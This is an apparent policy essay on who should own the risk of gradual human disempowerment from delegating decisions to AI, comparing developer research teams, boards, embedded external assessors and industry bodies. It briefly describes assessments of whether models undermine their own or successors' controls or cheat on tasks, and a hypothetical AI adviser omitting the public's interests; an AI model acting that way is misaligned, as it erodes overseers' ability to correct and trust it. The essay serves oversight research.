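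In its policy, Anthropic already concedes much of the case against a developer owning the risk itself. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. If Anthropic thinks outsiders should judge a risk it understands well, such as AI help with biological weapons, it would be odd for it to claim sole responsibility for the risk of society delegating decisions to AI, which it understands poorly.

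### Passing the burden along

Jan Kulveit, lead author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, complained in 2025 that when people hear how humans could lose influence in one part of society, they tend to rely on another part to preserve it. If he points out that automation could destroy most people's economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute income. If he says that a state that doesn't need people's labour or taxes may lose interest in them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold it to account. When he explains how AI could change culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy.

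Kulveit argues that each answer is reasonable but relies on some other system that the same change is weakening. He found this reasoning especially common among specialists, who understand one system well and expect another to provide the solution.

His co-author David Duvenaud, who used to lead a team at Anthropic, has described how redistribution could go wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that if people's only income were a payment from the state, many would in effect become full-time activists, because they could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more. They might also have to compete for resources with millions of simulated beings whom others found more sympathetic. The competition with simulated beings is very speculative, but the activism would require only that a government control almost everyone's income.

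Developers also pass on the burden when they say that society must supply the remedy. But the governments that are supposed to keep delegation within limits are also customers for AI. They run services such as benefits offices, where they could delegate decisions themselves, and they may ask an AI system to draft the rules on delegation.

Leaving a problem to somebody else can be reasonable. Carmakers leave speed limits to legislators, which works because legislators have accepted the job and the police enforce the limits. A developer that says society must decide about delegation could check whether any ministry or regulator has agreed to do so.

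Kulveit also thinks developers' staff have weak reasons to work on gradual disempowerment. The founders started these companies because they worried about power and the technical dangers of AI, and they planned around their influence over the technology. He is unsure whether that influence helps much against gradual disempowerment. He does not accuse individual researchers of bad faith.

Some of his readers explained more simply that they had heard a short version of the argument and found it unlikely. Another agreed the concern was important but had many ideas for technical alignment research and none for this problem. Duvenaud himself has called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than the danger of AI systems suddenly turning on people. A new team would therefore spend its first year or two working out what to measure, and executives who expected quick results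 might close it before it produced any.

### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

Another possibility is that nobody needs to own the risk because well-aligned AI systems will foresee it. Amodei has expressed a cautious version of this hope. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in January, ends its survey of dangers with the indirect effects of AI. These include harm from ordinary business incentives and from transactions that people nominally agree to. In one of his examples, an AI system tells a person what to do and say all day, and the person has a good life but no freedom or pride in it.

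To address this kind of harm, he proposes improving Claude's constitution so that models have users' long-term interests at heart in a way that thoughtful people would endorse. More broadly, he hopes people can use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent such problems, though he says this is not guaranteed. Fortune (2026) found it telling how often he cites the constitution as a protection against different dangers, since it also distinguishes Anthropic's models from its competitors', but he could still be right about its value.

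The hope has some basis, because a model could read the benefits office's staffing plans, work out that returning every claim to human staff would soon require doubling the workforce, and report this to the minister in plain language. It could do this every month for every office in the country, which is more than a team of ten could manage. A minister who distrusted the answer could ask a rival developer's model the same question.

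Kulveit replies that this assumes the AI system faithfully represents the people it advises. Powerful systems will mostly come from large companies and governments, and by the time they exist, weaker ones will already have changed how those institutions work and what goals they pursue. An AI adviser aligned with a ministry might warn about the ministry's budget without mentioning the public's influence over the ministry.

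Checking the advice could also become difficult. Duvenaud expects AI systems to be the most trustworthy source for almost everybody, even though people will hear about their biases and sometimes notice them. He compares the systems to Wikipedia, which has biases but is usually the best source for people who do not know an expert. Models trained on similar material might well share a blind spot, so asking a rival's model would be a weaker check than it seems.

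Even a perfect warning helps only if it reaches someone who can afford to act on it. The furniture maker's purchasing agent could warn the owners every year that the firm was becoming too dependent on it, and the owners could agree, but they would still lose money if they hired a human buyer and their rivals did not. Aligned AI could therefore help a great deal with information without changing authority or reach.

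### What developers can do that others cannot

Developers still have three advantages that make it hard to excuse them altogether. The first is data. A statistics office can survey firms about their use of AI, but the manager who fills in the form may not know how often staff overrule an agent. A developer can count approvals and interruptions in its own products as they happen. Anthropic has done this for its coding agent.

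Developers also set the defaults. A law on human review might take years to pass, whereas a developer can change a setting in its next release, see how customers respond and change it again. In the January essay, Amodei makes a general case for voluntary steps by companies, which he calls "a no-brainer", but he wants governments to intervene sparingly because laws can destroy economic value and coerce sceptics who may turn out to be right. He favours limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. For delegation, the companies hold much of that evidence in their records.

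Their influence on policy is a more doubtful advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation. A developer that owned the whole risk of delegation would have a lot of influence over how much delegation counted as too much, and it would probably judge its own sales to be within the limit. It would have less room to do this if it were responsible only for supplying the figures.

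### Teams, boards and trusts

The most modest design is a research team that can publish its findings but has no other power, which is roughly what developers have now. Such a team costs little to run, and one produced *Who's in Charge?*, the best available study of its kind. But executives can ignore the results and discourage the next study.

A developer could instead give a team a say over releases. For delegation, product launches would be a better point to intervene than model releases. In the earlier example, ten models each passed a sensible review while the benefits office handed half its work to AI. A team that reviewed products could ask whether a new claims-handling service keeps a record of who approved each decision, or whether a chatbot should be able to place an order without a separate confirmation. It would not have to prove that society was close to a disaster. But its members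 would argue against colleagues with sales targets, and the same executives would set both groups' pay.

Giving the responsibility to a body above the executives would help with that. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which the company said in 2024 could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. According to GovAI, the trust and the board must also approve a Risk Report if Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

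That rule would be useful for delegation, where a company can always argue that its rivals would do it anyway. Under a similar rule, a company that used this argument to justify launching a product would have to persuade people who did not own its shares. But the existing rule covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic chooses to assess in its reports, and Anthropic has not chosen to assess delegation. Directors and trustees also depend heavily on what staff tell them, so the board will not receive a report on delegation if no team measures it.

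### Assessors inside the company

Since October 2026, developers have been trying a more ambitious arrangement, in which outsiders work inside the company with much of the access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

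Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set out beforehand, and it decides what falls into each category.

The first large test came three weeks later, when METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could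 not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the aim as an independent evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The scope of each agreement is fairly narrow:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
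|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and possibly another test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | What goes on inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

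The time is also limited. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's project is six weeks long (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). That may be enough to find a flaw in a test, but somebody studying how customers' habits change would need to come back every year.

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.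 OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for these assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that the assessments are happening at all and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but he agrees that the company has not kept Altman's pledge. Under the publication terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so.

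Karpf doubts that any voluntary scheme of this kind can last. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also worries about pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects evaluators who sit beside its staff for a fifth of the money to eventually apply to join them. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed.

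Legal backing would answer part of this criticism, and Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. But even well-paid evaluators with legal backing need some influence over decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the exercise "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in developers' decisions.

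A more basic limitation of the agreements is that even an evaluator with full access to the company would have no claim about societal delegation to check. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and Apollo Research proposes that they confirm or refute specific claims that developers make about safety. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has made a specific, checkable claim about how much its customers delegate.

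### A body that several developers fund

No single supplier to the benefits office can see that AI decides half of the office's claims, but a body that collected figures from all five suppliers could. Each supplier would report how many claims its AI had decided, the office would report how many it had received, and the body would publish the total share decided by AI without revealing each supplier's part. The figure would be a minimum, because it would leave out claims decided by any open-weight model the office ran on its own computers.

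Such a body could also spread the burden of restraint across suppliers. If all five agreed to switch human review on by default, none would lose customers to the other four. Anthropic already makes some commitments that depend on its competitors' behaviour, so it would not need a new principle to join. It would need confidence that the others were complying, which the body could provide.

American electricity companies set up something comparable in 1979, after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects members' plants and tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare. But those companies knew that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors, and a government regulator oversaw them. An AI developer has less to fear from a rival whose customers delegate too much, because the harm would be slow and hard to trace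 to anyone.

Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators may suspect a cartel when rivals agree on how to restrict their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally difficult and need government support. Companies could probably defend publishing combined statistics more easily than jointly limiting sales. An industry body that depended on its members' subscriptions might also criticize one company's failings more readily than the whole industry's, because all its members would have an interest in growth.

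The five designs have different weaknesses:

| Design | Information | Authority | Independence | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research team that only publishes | Good for one company's users | None | Weak: executives control its budget and staff often own shares | Public debate |
| Team with a say over releases | Good for one company's users | Strong while executives support it | Weak, with more commercial pressure | Customers, through product settings |
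| Board committee or benefit trust | Whatever staff report to it | Strong but slow | Better, if members own no shares | Customers, through the company's decisions |
| Embedded assessors | Deep, within an agreed scope | None beyond publishing | Fair, though the company controls access | Several developers, if the same assessor works at each |
| Body funded by several developers | Potentially the widest | Only what members give it | Fair: no one member can easily close it, but all want growth | Members and their customers |

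A developer could combine a research team that collects the figures, an assessor who checks them, and a board committee that decides what to change. This would meet the tests of information, authority and independence reasonably well for that company's products. But it would have little effect on rivals, and no effect on a council that downloaded a free model.

### Owning a defined part

The whole risk includes people losing influence over their economies, governments and culture. No team at a developer could pass the four tests for all of it, and most people would not want one to try. A developer can own part of the risk if it defines that part clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether it has done the job.

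Publishing delegation data is the most obvious candidate. A developer could report each year roughly how many decisions its models made in fields such as lending, hiring and public benefits, how many of the products involved had a human approval step, and how often people used that step to change the outcome. It could leave out categories with only a handful of customers so that nobody could identify individual customers. Staff would have to define what counts as a decision, and their first definitions would be crude. Customers who do their checking in a separate system would also look more careless than they are. But figures calculated the same way each year would still show a trend, and an embedded assessor could verify that staff had not quietly changed the method.

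A developer could also take responsibility for its default settings for human review, though a simple default achieves less than it appears to. By the tenth release, the benefits office lets AI decide 50,000 claims a year. Suppose the product by default sends one in twenty of these to a caseworker, who decides the claim without seeing the model's answer. Caseworkers would then decide 2,500 claims a year, which is enough work for two and a half of them.

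The model gets 1.5 per cent of its decisions wrong and the caseworkers get 8 per cent wrong. If every claim has one right and one wrong answer, and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 230 claims a year. In nearly 200 of these, the caseworker will be wrong. A manager who looked at the results could sensibly conclude that the review was a waste of money and end it. If the model's error rate then doubled, the number of disagreements would rise only to about 260, which a busy office could easily miss.

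A better default would send each disagreement to a senior caseworker. The office would then learn the model's real error rate, and the junior staff would learn where they had gone wrong, which would maintain their skills. Designing and testing such a system is ordinary product work, and the people who build the product are the right people to do it.

Even this would not ensure that the office could return to having people decide every claim. If AI eventually decided all 100,000 claims, reviewing one in twenty would occupy five caseworkers, and the office would have to hire 95 more to take back all the decisions. The developer's role would be to supply the figures a government needs to anticipate this.

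Finally, developers could own the risk from their own delegation of decisions to AI, which both Altman and Anthropic have raised as a worry. A company comes much closer to passing the tests here than anywhere else, because it owns the records, employs the people who approve or overrule the model, and can change the arrangement without asking a customer. It would still have a commercial reason to delegate more, so it would need someone independent to review what it delegates.

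METR's assessment at Anthropic was already a step in that direction, because the speed-up it measured came from research work that people had handed to AI. The evaluators studied how fast AI development might go, rather than whether Anthropic's staff could still do the work themselves. An assessment could cover both by testing, for instance, whether a research team could keep going for a month without Claude. Anthropic could run the trial on one team and let METR publish the result.
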